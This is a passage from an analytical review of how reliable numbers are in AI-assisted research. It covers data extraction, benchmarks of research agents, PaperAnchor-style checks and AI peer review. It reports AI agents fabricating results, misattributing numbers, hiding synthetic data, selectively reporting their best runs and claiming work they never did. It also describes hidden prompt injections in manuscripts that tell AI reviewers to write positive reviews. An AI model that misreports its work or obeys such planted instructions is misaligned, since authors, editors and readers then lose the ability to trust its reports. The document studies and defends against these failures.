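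Much of the delay occurs before peer review. Among journal articles with known submission dates, the median model age at submission was 299 days, and journals then took a median of 137 days to publish. Preprints had a shorter delay, with a median model age of 218 days.

Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison appeared in December 2025 but tested Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably do better, at least on figures. *Material Database Agent* (2026) had models from 2024 to 2026 read the same published curve, and the average error fell from 3.44 with GPT-5.2 to 1.27 with GPT-5.4. That test used only one curve, though, and a newer model isn't always better at a particular task.

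The kinds of error may persist after the published error rates are out of date, because a model that reads every digit correctly can still take a number from the wrong treatment group.

### Where a human check is enough

The evidence supports having an AI assistant extract data first if a person then checks every value against the paper, or using it as an extra extractor alongside a person. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and errors in 5.2% of the extracted data. For graphs, *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) recommends having the model propose data points and a person correct them in a program that overlays them on the image. An AI search can add papers to a manual search, but the results above don't justify using it instead.

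The evidence does not support including unchecked values in a pooled estimate. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* reaches the same conclusion and says that complex statistics in particular need human oversight. The review organisation Cochrane requires two reviewers to extract outcome data independently, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026).

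There is also no good evidence for having an LLM do the checking. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from ten sources and asked an LLM to review it. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. The researchers also swapped columns and rows, which left 40 cells with the wrong content. The model noticed none of these errors and gave page numbers as evidence that the cells were correct. Newer models may well do better, and the 2026 protocol includes a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 can find and correct its own errors.

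A human check can also be less reliable than it seems. In the system that Kosuri and colleagues built, two reviewers work without seeing each other's entries, but both see the AI's answer first, so both may accept an answer that is plausible but wrong. For outcome data, at least one reviewer should extract the numbers before seeing the AI's version.

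## Numbers that AI agents report from their own experiments

Numbers that a research agent reports from its own experiments are harder to check than numbers an AI assistant copies from published papers, because the evidence is in code, logs and result files that few readers ever see.

### Invented, misattributed or selected

Suppose an agent trains a program to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays and reports that it is 91% accurate. The number is fabricated if the agent never tested the program, and misattributed if 91% was the score of the older program that the new one was meant to beat.

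Selective reporting is harder to see. Training usually starts from random values, so the same program scores a little differently each time. The agent might train it ten times, get scores from 88% to 91%, and report only the 91%. The program did score 91%, but a reader who takes that as typical is misled. If scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten averages about 1.5 points above the mean. An agent that compares its best of ten with a single run of an equally good older program would therefore, on average, report an improvement of about 1.5 points that doesn't exist.

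An auditor needs a list of the runs that the paper leaves out, because tracing the 91% to the run that produced it would not show that the run was selected.

### How often agents' papers fail

*MLR-Bench* (2025) tested AI agents on 201 tasks drawn from workshops at three machine learning conferences. The agents had to come up with an idea, run experiments and write a paper. In about 80% of cases, the coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) produced experimental results that were fabricated or invalid. Researchers still quote that figure, but it describes the agents of 2025 and counts fabricated and invalid results together.

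Some of the same researchers later built a tool that checks each number separately. In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent extract the numerical results from 144 AI-written papers and compare them with the papers' code and logs. If the comparison was inconclusive, the agent reran the experiment. It confirmed half of the 6,978 claims, could not verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts agreed with 142 of the 144 fabrications it had flagged. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications it had missed.

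In that count, "fabricated" covers any mismatch between a paper and its code, including an honest bug. In the largest group of claims, the code did not carry out the experiment the paper described. For 44.6% of the claims in this group, the code used a simulated or fixed value in place of part of the experiment. One script set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported 85.5% as a measurement. If only simulated, fixed or mock values count as fabrication, the rate falls from 21.2% to about 8%.

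Rates also varied widely between systems. Chen and colleagues judged that more than half of the claims from MLR-Agent, a 2025 system, were fabricated, compared with 0.4% of those from FARS, a 2026 system. They also found at least one fabrication in 38 of 54 submissions to a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author.

In October 2026, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished ways to follow up their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 of the resulting problems. GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, then read each of the agents' papers with its code and logs and answered a list of questions about it four times.

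Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents never passed. A submission failed the check if it failed a single question. If passing 90% of the questions had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed.

Among the 114 that failed, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented fixed values as computed results, whereas fixed and simulated values were the most common problem in the older papers in FabScore. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, but newer agents seem to run their experiments more often and then describe them wrongly.

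### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity check doesn't explain where a wrong number came from. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) investigated this using the files that Lee and colleagues released. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

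Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as values for something else, and the annotators found no source for the remaining six. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, existed in the files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, and correcting for that lowered the share to 81%.

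| Reported in the paper as | Recorded in the agent's files as |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the older method it was compared with |
| Error of 0.045 | The standard deviation of a different run |
| Error of 0.144 for one model | The error of another model |
| Overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that when agents fail in this benchmark, they typically misattribute a number rather than invent one. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the agents' files. That count alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something. When the researchers changed the last digits of the reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared in the files. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 would have matched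 by coincidence even if all had been invented.

Most of the matching entries were closely related results, such as the older method's score on the same measure, and only a few were unrelated lines, such as the timer in the table. This is better evidence of misattribution, because an agent is much more likely to have copied a related result from the wrong place than to have invented a number that happened to match it. Misattribution is probably the main problem, but "four in five" is too precise.

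The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing but not saved them.

The sample also leaves out whole numbers, which are often counts or years. It therefore misses false claims about how much work an agent did, such as how many times it repeated an experiment. The judge did find errors of this kind. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the agent had run 320. Because part of the reported work was never done in such cases, the true share of invented numbers may be higher than a study of decimals and percentages suggests.

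### One accuracy value in three files

Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported number catches few unsupported numbers. In the two parts of the labelled sample, this test accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Suppose a paper reports that a new model reaches 91.4% accuracy on the test set, and the value 0.914 appears in three files. The first file records the new model's test accuracy, so the claim is correct. The second records an older model's accuracy on a different set of data, and the third is a settings file that sets 0.914 as the accuracy at which training stops. If the first file instead recorded 0.902, the claim would be false, but a search for 0.914 would still find it in the other two files and accept the claim.

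Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. It gives each matching entry the score

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of meaningful words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the entry's labels and file path. The numerator is the number of words in both sets, and C ∪ E contains every word in either. Suppose C contains 16 words.

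| Entry containing 0.914 | Words in its labels | Words shared with the paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, test accuracy | 6 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Older model, accuracy on other data | 6 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy at which to stop training | 5 | 1 | 0.06 |

The checker requires a score of at least 0.12, so only the first entry qualifies. If that file contains 0.902 instead, the best remaining score is 0.11 and the checker does not certify the claim.

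A number must pass a second test before the checker certifies it. The checker repeats the search with ten nearby values, from 90.4% to 92.4%, and the number being checked must score higher than all of them. This guards against certifying a wrong value that happens to appear under a suitable label.

The checker can still certify a wrong number. Suppose the new model averaged 90.2% over five runs but scored 91.4% in one of them. The labels for that run would share almost as many words with the paper as the labels for the average do, so the checker might certify 91.4% as the average.

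### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source. So a certified number is about 92% likely to be what the paper says it is. But the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical submission.

Of the labelled numbers, 126 were not certified, but 80 of those were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong for 63% of them. A correct number can score below 0.12 when its sentence reports several results, because most of the surrounding words describe the other results. It can also fail when the same file holds a grid of similar results, because a nearby value then scores just as well.

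Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators and asked it to do the same job. It accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. A sensible procedure is to accept numbers that both methods accept and have a person check the rest.

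In 99 of the submissions, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker recognised about half of the traceable numbers whichever agent had written them. But the checker must have recognised far more than half of GPT-6 Astra's traceable numbers, since it certified 76% of all that agent's numbers, nearly all of them correctly. Some of the gap must therefore come from clearer labels in GPT-6 Astra's files.

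### A second judge

The figure of 21 passes out of 135 also depends on which model grades the submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them using the official questions and grading code. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had passed six. Their verdicts matched on 22 of the 30, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed.

Random variation explains little of this, because each judge nearly always gave the same answers when it graded a submission again. Both judges also ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's second and the openly released models last. The official judge was itself one of the agents under test and might have favored OpenAI's agents, but the Anthropic judge also ranked them first. The Anthropic judge was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 submissions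 that could easily be chance.

Experts haven't settled the questions on which the judges disagreed, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate. The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the pass rate. A benchmark score of 16% could plausibly have been twice as high with another judge.

### Recomputing numbers as the agent writes

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker has to guess which result a sentence refers to. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) avoid this by requiring the agent to give the source of each number. Their program, released in November 2026, works inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

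Whenever the agent adds or changes a number, it must also write a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. PaperAnchor runs the recipe as soon as the agent edits the paper. The number passes if

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

where r is the recipe's result, v is the printed number and d is its number of decimal places. If the recipe gives 81.8421, the agent can print 81.8, because the difference of 0.0421 is within the limit of 0.05. If it prints 84.8, the number fails and the agent receives a message with the correct value.

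Two further rules make cheating harder. The recipe must read data files that existed before the writing session began and have not changed since, so the agent can't create a file to support its number. The recipe also can't contain the printed number or round the result.

Nguyen and Bagci tested the program by planting up to six errors in each of 24 drafts. Most of the errors made the draft's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review, under seven arrangements.

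| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available if the agent chose to run it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
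| Software fills in numbers from the recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering Sonnet the check made almost no difference, but automatic checks removed every planted error. A message worked as well as a refusal and took fewer than half as many turns. When offered the check, Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one planted error in seven and Opus left none, though both took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet. With automatic messages, none of the three models left any planted errors.

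The planted errors were easier to catch than errors agents make on their own, because each of the numbers involved already had a correct recipe. Nguyen and Bagci drew a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, and about 4% were wrong. Without any check, writers added an average of 31 numbers per paper. If 4% of those are wrong and errors are independent, about 7 in 10 papers would contain at least one wrong number.

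People rechecked 122 of the 300 numbers by hand and found 16 errors. PaperAnchor's method had detected 14 of them, and a program that searched for matching stored values had detected three. PaperAnchor's method also flagged 27 correct numbers, so about two in three of its flags were false. An agent that changed every flagged number without checking it would introduce new errors, so PaperAnchor's message includes an instruction to check the recipe first.

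PaperAnchor missed two errors. In both, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one, the paper reported 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the correct count was 12. PaperAnchor can't detect this kind of error because it relies on the agent's account of what the number means.

The rule about data files has a similar limit, because it protects only files that existed before the writing began. If the same agent ran the experiments earlier and saved invented results, a recipe that read those results would pass. PaperAnchor is therefore best suited to papers based on data that someone else collected or has already checked.

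The 4% error rate comes from agents that were writing up other people's results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labels suggest that roughly a quarter of the numbers were unsupported in the submissions to Into the Unknown, where agents ran the experiments themselves. The two studies used different agents and definitions, but an agent will probably make more mistakes when it has to keep track of its own failed runs, changed settings and half-finished comparisons.

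### Choosing the best run

None of these checks is designed to catch selective reporting. If an agent trains a model ten times and reports the best score, that score is in the files under the right label, and a recipe can recalculate it exactly.

The clearest evidence that AI agents overstate their own results comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes how two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

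According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their working notes show that it was deliberate. Once Epoch AI removed the selection that its rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Into the Unknown reports that its judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the relevant checks. That may be an underestimate, because detecting selective reporting requires a complete record of what the agent tried. Lee and colleagues asked agents for such records, including, in some tasks, a plan written before the final tests, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files. When a record is missing, nobody can rule out selective reporting, though the gap doesn't prove that it occurred.

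Accurate numbers alone would not make the papers good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rate, but the result is consistent with *Into the Unknown*, where even the 21 submissions that passed the integrity check fell short of the scientists' conditions.

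### Does pressure to finish make agents invent data?

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) tested whether language models, like people, sometimes fabricate results because they have to deliver something. They wrote 33 research tasks containing traps, such as an empty data file, and gave them to seven models from late 2025 and early 2026. They judged 15.6% of the 231 runs to be outright misconduct and another 18.6% to be unsound in some other way.

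In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a file for machine sensor readings that contained column headings but no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and issued a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. By contrast, no model broke the rule against using test data during training, perhaps because textbooks so often warn against this.

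The standard instructions pressured the models by explicitly forbidding them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues removed those lines and repeated the three tasks with missing data, running each three times per model.

| Outcome in 63 runs | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Model completed the task with synthetic data | 36 | 35 |
| Model did so without disclosing it | 13 | 2 |

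Removing the instructions that pressured the models hardly changed how often they made up data, but they hid it much less often. Synthetic data become fabricated only when a paper presents them as real, so these instructions seem to have caused most of the fabrication in these tasks. Developers could remove them without any drawback. Disclosure did not always solve the problem, because some reports disclosed the limitation in one section but left the conclusions unchanged.

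The evidence is fairly thin. The 63 runs repeat just 21 combinations of model and task, and the researchers labelled the results themselves without measuring how well they agreed. They also overstate one finding, concluding that every model, when given an empty dataset, generated data instead of reporting that the task was impossible. Their own table shows that this happened in only 57% of the runs.

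Into the Unknown gave agents no time limit and let them restart up to five times, but many still claimed work they had not done. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had treated a limited check as proof that nothing was wrong. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from the same incomplete list, so the check showed all 41 runs as finished, and the agent accepted the result. This looks more like poor record-keeping than a response to pressure.

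Nguyen and Bagci tested a different kind of pressure by adding a note in which the "lead author" told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. Sonnet still corrected all 96 errors that made the paper's method look better when the automatic check was running. When the check was only available on request, Sonnet left about half of them in place, with or without the note. But the note was a single instruction, and an agent whose training had rewarded it for impressive results might be harder to correct.

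## AI-written peer reviews, and whether AI reviewers catch fabrication

Peer reviewers could catch fabricated references and results before publication, but many reviewers now use LLMs. An LLM can make things up in a review just as it can in a paper, but it can also check every equation and number in a manuscript, which few people have time to do.

### Polishing, drafting and automated review

A reviewer who has read a paper and formed an opinion may ask an LLM to correct the English in the report. Another reviewer may have an LLM write the report from the manuscript, then submit it almost unchanged. The editor then receives the LLM's judgement but thinks it is a specialist's.

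A journal or conference can also run an AI reviewer itself, openly and with its own safeguards. AAAI, a large AI conference, tried this for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the 2026 report on the pilot, describes using a second LLM to judge the quality of the AI reviews.

Anyone who wants to count AI-written reviews has to separate drafting from polishing, usually with nothing to go on but the finished text.

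### How many reviews LLMs write

A Stanford study estimated that LLMs had generated up to about 17% of the sentences in 50,000 computer science reviews from 2023 and 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*. That figure is now out of date, and it doesn't mean that LLMs wrote 17% of the reviews.

The AI conference ICLR publishes its peer reviews. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

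Another detector gives a much lower figure. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's EditLens on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

| Classified as | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Written by a person | 44% | 34% |

The two detectors found signs of AI in 56% and 66% of the reviews, but gave different estimates of how many of those an LLM drafted from scratch. The true share is unknown, so the fairest estimate is between one in 20 and one in four.

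False alarms explain little of that gap. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged about 3% of human reviews that an LLM had polished. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of all human reviews and caught every AI-generated one, the true share of AI-generated reviews at ICLR would be (0.21 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), or 18.6%. But 3% is a serious error rate for a conference that wants to punish people. If half of the 75,800 reviews were written by humans and polished by an LLM, Pangram would wrongly flag about 1,100 of them.

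Detection software often flags the same reviews that authors suspect are AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. The detector Pangram classed 50 as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. This is weak confirmation, because some authors may have run a detector before complaining.

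The rise in AI-written peer reviews is better established than their exact share. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a classifier on ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, and found that the share classified as AI-generated rose each year from 2022 to 2025. The classifier labeled all 320 reviews in its training set correctly, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on later reviews, many of which mix human and AI writing.

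There is less evidence about journals because most keep their reviews confidential. About 19% of researchers said in 2025 that they had used an LLM in some part of reviewing, according to TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*. Surveys like this probably underestimate LLM use, since many venues forbid it.

### Made-up criticism

A review contains a fabrication if it criticises something that isn't in the paper, cites an invented reference or reports an invented number. For example, a reviewer might object to the age of the placebo group in a study that had no placebo group, tell the authors to cite a 2024 trial that doesn't exist, or complain that accuracy fell to 71% on a dataset the authors never used.

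Authors want their papers accepted, so they have a reason to do what a reviewer asks. If an AI-written review suggests citing a trial that doesn't exist, an author who adds it without looking it up puts an invented reference into the literature. An editor who hasn't read the paper closely may also reject it over a flaw that the review wrongly reports.

Some AI tools have praised a blank PDF, according to The Washington Post, but nobody seems to have counted how many real reviews contain made-up criticism or invented references. ICLR's public reviews would be a good place to start, since the methods for checking bibliographies would also work on them. Even a low rate of invented citations could affect many reviews. A sample of 100 AI reviews from the AAAI pilot contained 1,356 citations, or about 14 each. If 1% of such citations were invented, about one review in eight would contain at least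 one.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often AI reviewers invent problems. The researchers gave AI reviewers 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and checked whether the problems they raised were real. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. But among systems built on leading models, 30% of the criticisms of the mathematics were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine learning papers. Some of these errors were presumably misreadings rather than inventions, but an author should still check an AI-written objection to an equation before changing anything.

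### Errors planted in real papers

Zubeldia and colleagues also planted 357 errors in copies of the same preprints. Some errors were in the mathematics or the numbers, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Others were false accounts of what a cited paper had found, or abstracts that contradicted the results. A panel of LLMs judged whether each review mentioned each error. A person checked the panel's verdicts for only one paper.

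| AI reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False criticisms, astrophysics | False criticisms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | under 10% |
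| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 11.1% | under 9% | 3.5% |

The last two columns give the share of each system's criticisms of the unaltered papers that were clearly false.

A hurried reviewer is most likely to type a one-sentence request, and the result then depends heavily on the model. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Gemini's detection rate on the machine learning papers from 11.1% to 51.1%. Other changes to the prompt may help less. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found no clear, consistent benefit from giving models examples and having them revise their reviews. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the planted errors.

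Misreported citations were the hardest errors to find in the astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, is required to open the cited papers. It found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. Similarly, Claude Sonnet got no benefit from an optional number check. On the machine learning papers, several models did as well as Skepthical without opening the sources, probably because their training had covered that literature.

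Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. Two independent systems as good as the best one should find about 92 between them, so the systems' findings must have overlapped a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a more extreme case where nine AI judges shared so many errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

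The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is worrying because a fabricated study may also leave out details such as where and when the data were collected.

The best AI reviewers seem to find more planted errors than people do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript, and that training helped little. The comparison is loose because the human trials used different papers and errors, and a person who has already found two fatal flaws may not bother to list the rest. Journals also miss suspect references. In one set of preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references survived to publication.

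### Papers with no experiments behind them

Planted errors usually contradict something else in the paper or in a source it cites, so a reviewer can catch them by looking for contradictions. Even a reviewer who is good at this may miss a fabricated study, because it can be perfectly consistent.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-5 write AI research papers with results it made up, and having three other OpenAI models review them. To set a cut-off for acceptance, they had the same reviewer models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, then chose the score that came closest to reproducing the conference's 32% acceptance rate.

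The AI reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed spectacular improvements, about twice the conference's acceptance rate for real submissions. A slightly lower cut-off gives the often-quoted figure of 82%. Papers that relied on flattering comparisons with older methods had the lowest acceptance rate, at 32%.

At least one AI reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on how GPT-5 had embellished them. Nearly all of these concerns came from one model, o3, which still scored 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged high enough for acceptance.

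Jiang and colleagues then asked the models directly whether papers were fabricated, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini, review and check | 0% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0% | 0% |
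| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% |

Only the first row looks at all useful, and even that would fail in practice, because if one submission in 100 were fabricated, fewer than 2% of o3's flags would be correct. Asking for the check also raised the share of papers the reviewers accepted from 28% to 44%.

These models are now old, and current ones may well do better, since most of the findings about LLMs that Queen and Zou retested had faded within 15 months. But even with a better model, a reviewer who sees only the paper can't know whether anyone ran the experiment. Human reviewers have the same difficulty, though Jiang and colleagues did not test them. AI reviewers do much better when they can also see the experiment's logs, according to earlier work that Nguyen and Bagci cite.

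### Comments and scores

Even the newest models give scores that don't match what they write in their reviews. Before testing PaperAnchor, their program for recalculating an agent's numbers, Nguyen and Bagci had three current Claude models review 60 recent preprints in several versions. When five numbers in a paper were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. The count includes reviews that simply repeated a wrong number in their summary, so it doesn't show how many reviews caught an error.

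In another version, the researchers removed the experiments section and every table, and no model's average score fell by as much as 10 points. An editor can't learn much about whether a paper's evidence is sound from a score that hardly changes when all the evidence is removed.

AI scores at ICLR 2026 also predicted the conference's decisions less well than human scores did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared them on 8,015 papers that had at least one human and one apparently AI-generated review. The average human score had an AUC of 0.82 and the average AI score 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gap was smaller, 0.80 against 0.75, among papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The conference's decisions aren't always right, so the AUC measures agreement with the organisers more than quality.

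An editor who uses an AI review should therefore read its comments but give its score little weight. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a paper flagged for an integrity concern only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

### Real errors that AI has found

AI reviewers also find mistakes that nobody planted. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three models reviewed 82 papers from Nature-family journals, and 45 scientists judged the results. The models were limited to five criticisms per paper and were warned that experts would check every claim. They sometimes found real errors that the human reviewers had missed.

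The unaltered preprints in Zubeldia and colleagues' test also had flaws. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the 15 astrophysics papers. The checkers judged only three to be clearly false and either confirmed the rest or found them ambiguous.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, concludes that an LLM's judgement of a paper's technical quality is informative, but does not claim that it can replace a referee's judgement of the same thing. It suggests that authors run an LLM check before they submit. This seems sensible, because authors can share their own manuscripts without breaching confidentiality and are best placed to recognise false alarms.

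### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some authors have hidden instructions in their manuscripts that tell an AI reviewer to praise the paper. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported 17 such preprints, with authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechRepublic. A commentary, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18. One author defended the instructions as a test of whether reviewers were breaking the rules by using AI. The commentary rejects that defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A genuine test could have used a harmless instruction.

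By November 2026, hidden instructions had also turned up in the published literature. Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal paper containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review", according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch also described a preprint in which Nick Brown, co-inventor of the GRIM test, had found an instruction that was missing from the journal version. Brown searched for typical wording, which misses instructions phrased differently, so the known cases are a minimum.

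It is less clear whether current models follow hidden instructions to praise a paper. The organisers of ICML, another large AI conference, tested leading models shortly before the deadline for 2026 submissions, and most followed a hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But that instruction only asked for certain phrases in the review, and a model that follows it might still not inflate a score when told to. Even so, a reviewer can't safely assume that a model will ignore an instruction to praise the paper.

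ICML treated these hidden instructions as misconduct in 2025, even though it banned reviewers from using LLMs. Its statement, quoted in Willison (2025), compares the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. The statement accepts hidden instructions meant only to detect AI use, and ICML itself used them for that purpose the following year.

### What conferences found when they checked

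ICML had two policies for reviewers in 2026. One banned LLMs entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, one aim was to respect authors who don't want their papers fed to an LLM. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They hid an instruction in every submission asking any LLM to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The list allows about 14 billion pairs. If a person's review happened to contain ten of the phrases, it would contain 45 pairs, and the chance of the chosen pair being among them would be about three in a billion. A person also inspected every match. False accusations should therefore be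 far rarer than with software that judges writing style.

The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, whose designated reviewers had broken the ban. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews.

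This method mainly catches people who give the whole file to an LLM and paste in the answer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports a randomised comparison of the two policies in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. The 506 reviewers would amount to 22.5% only if the ban had covered about 2,250 people. A conference with roughly 80,000 reviews probably had many more than that under the ban, so most violations must have gone undetected. In the comparison, the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, possibly because the ban did not change reviewers' behaviour much.

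Traps can also harm innocent authors. NeurIPS hid instructions in submissions too, and a reviewer named Auer at first rejected a paper because of them, thinking its authors were cheating. Auer withdrew the complaint after finding similar text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Other reviewers may not have realised their mistake.

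For 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs but required them to disclose it and take responsibility for the output. It also forbade false or misleading claims, whether or not an LLM had helped, and planned penalties for violations. The rule against false claims deals with fabricated criticism more directly than a ban on LLMs does, because an author can show that a reference in a review doesn't exist without proving that an LLM wrote it.

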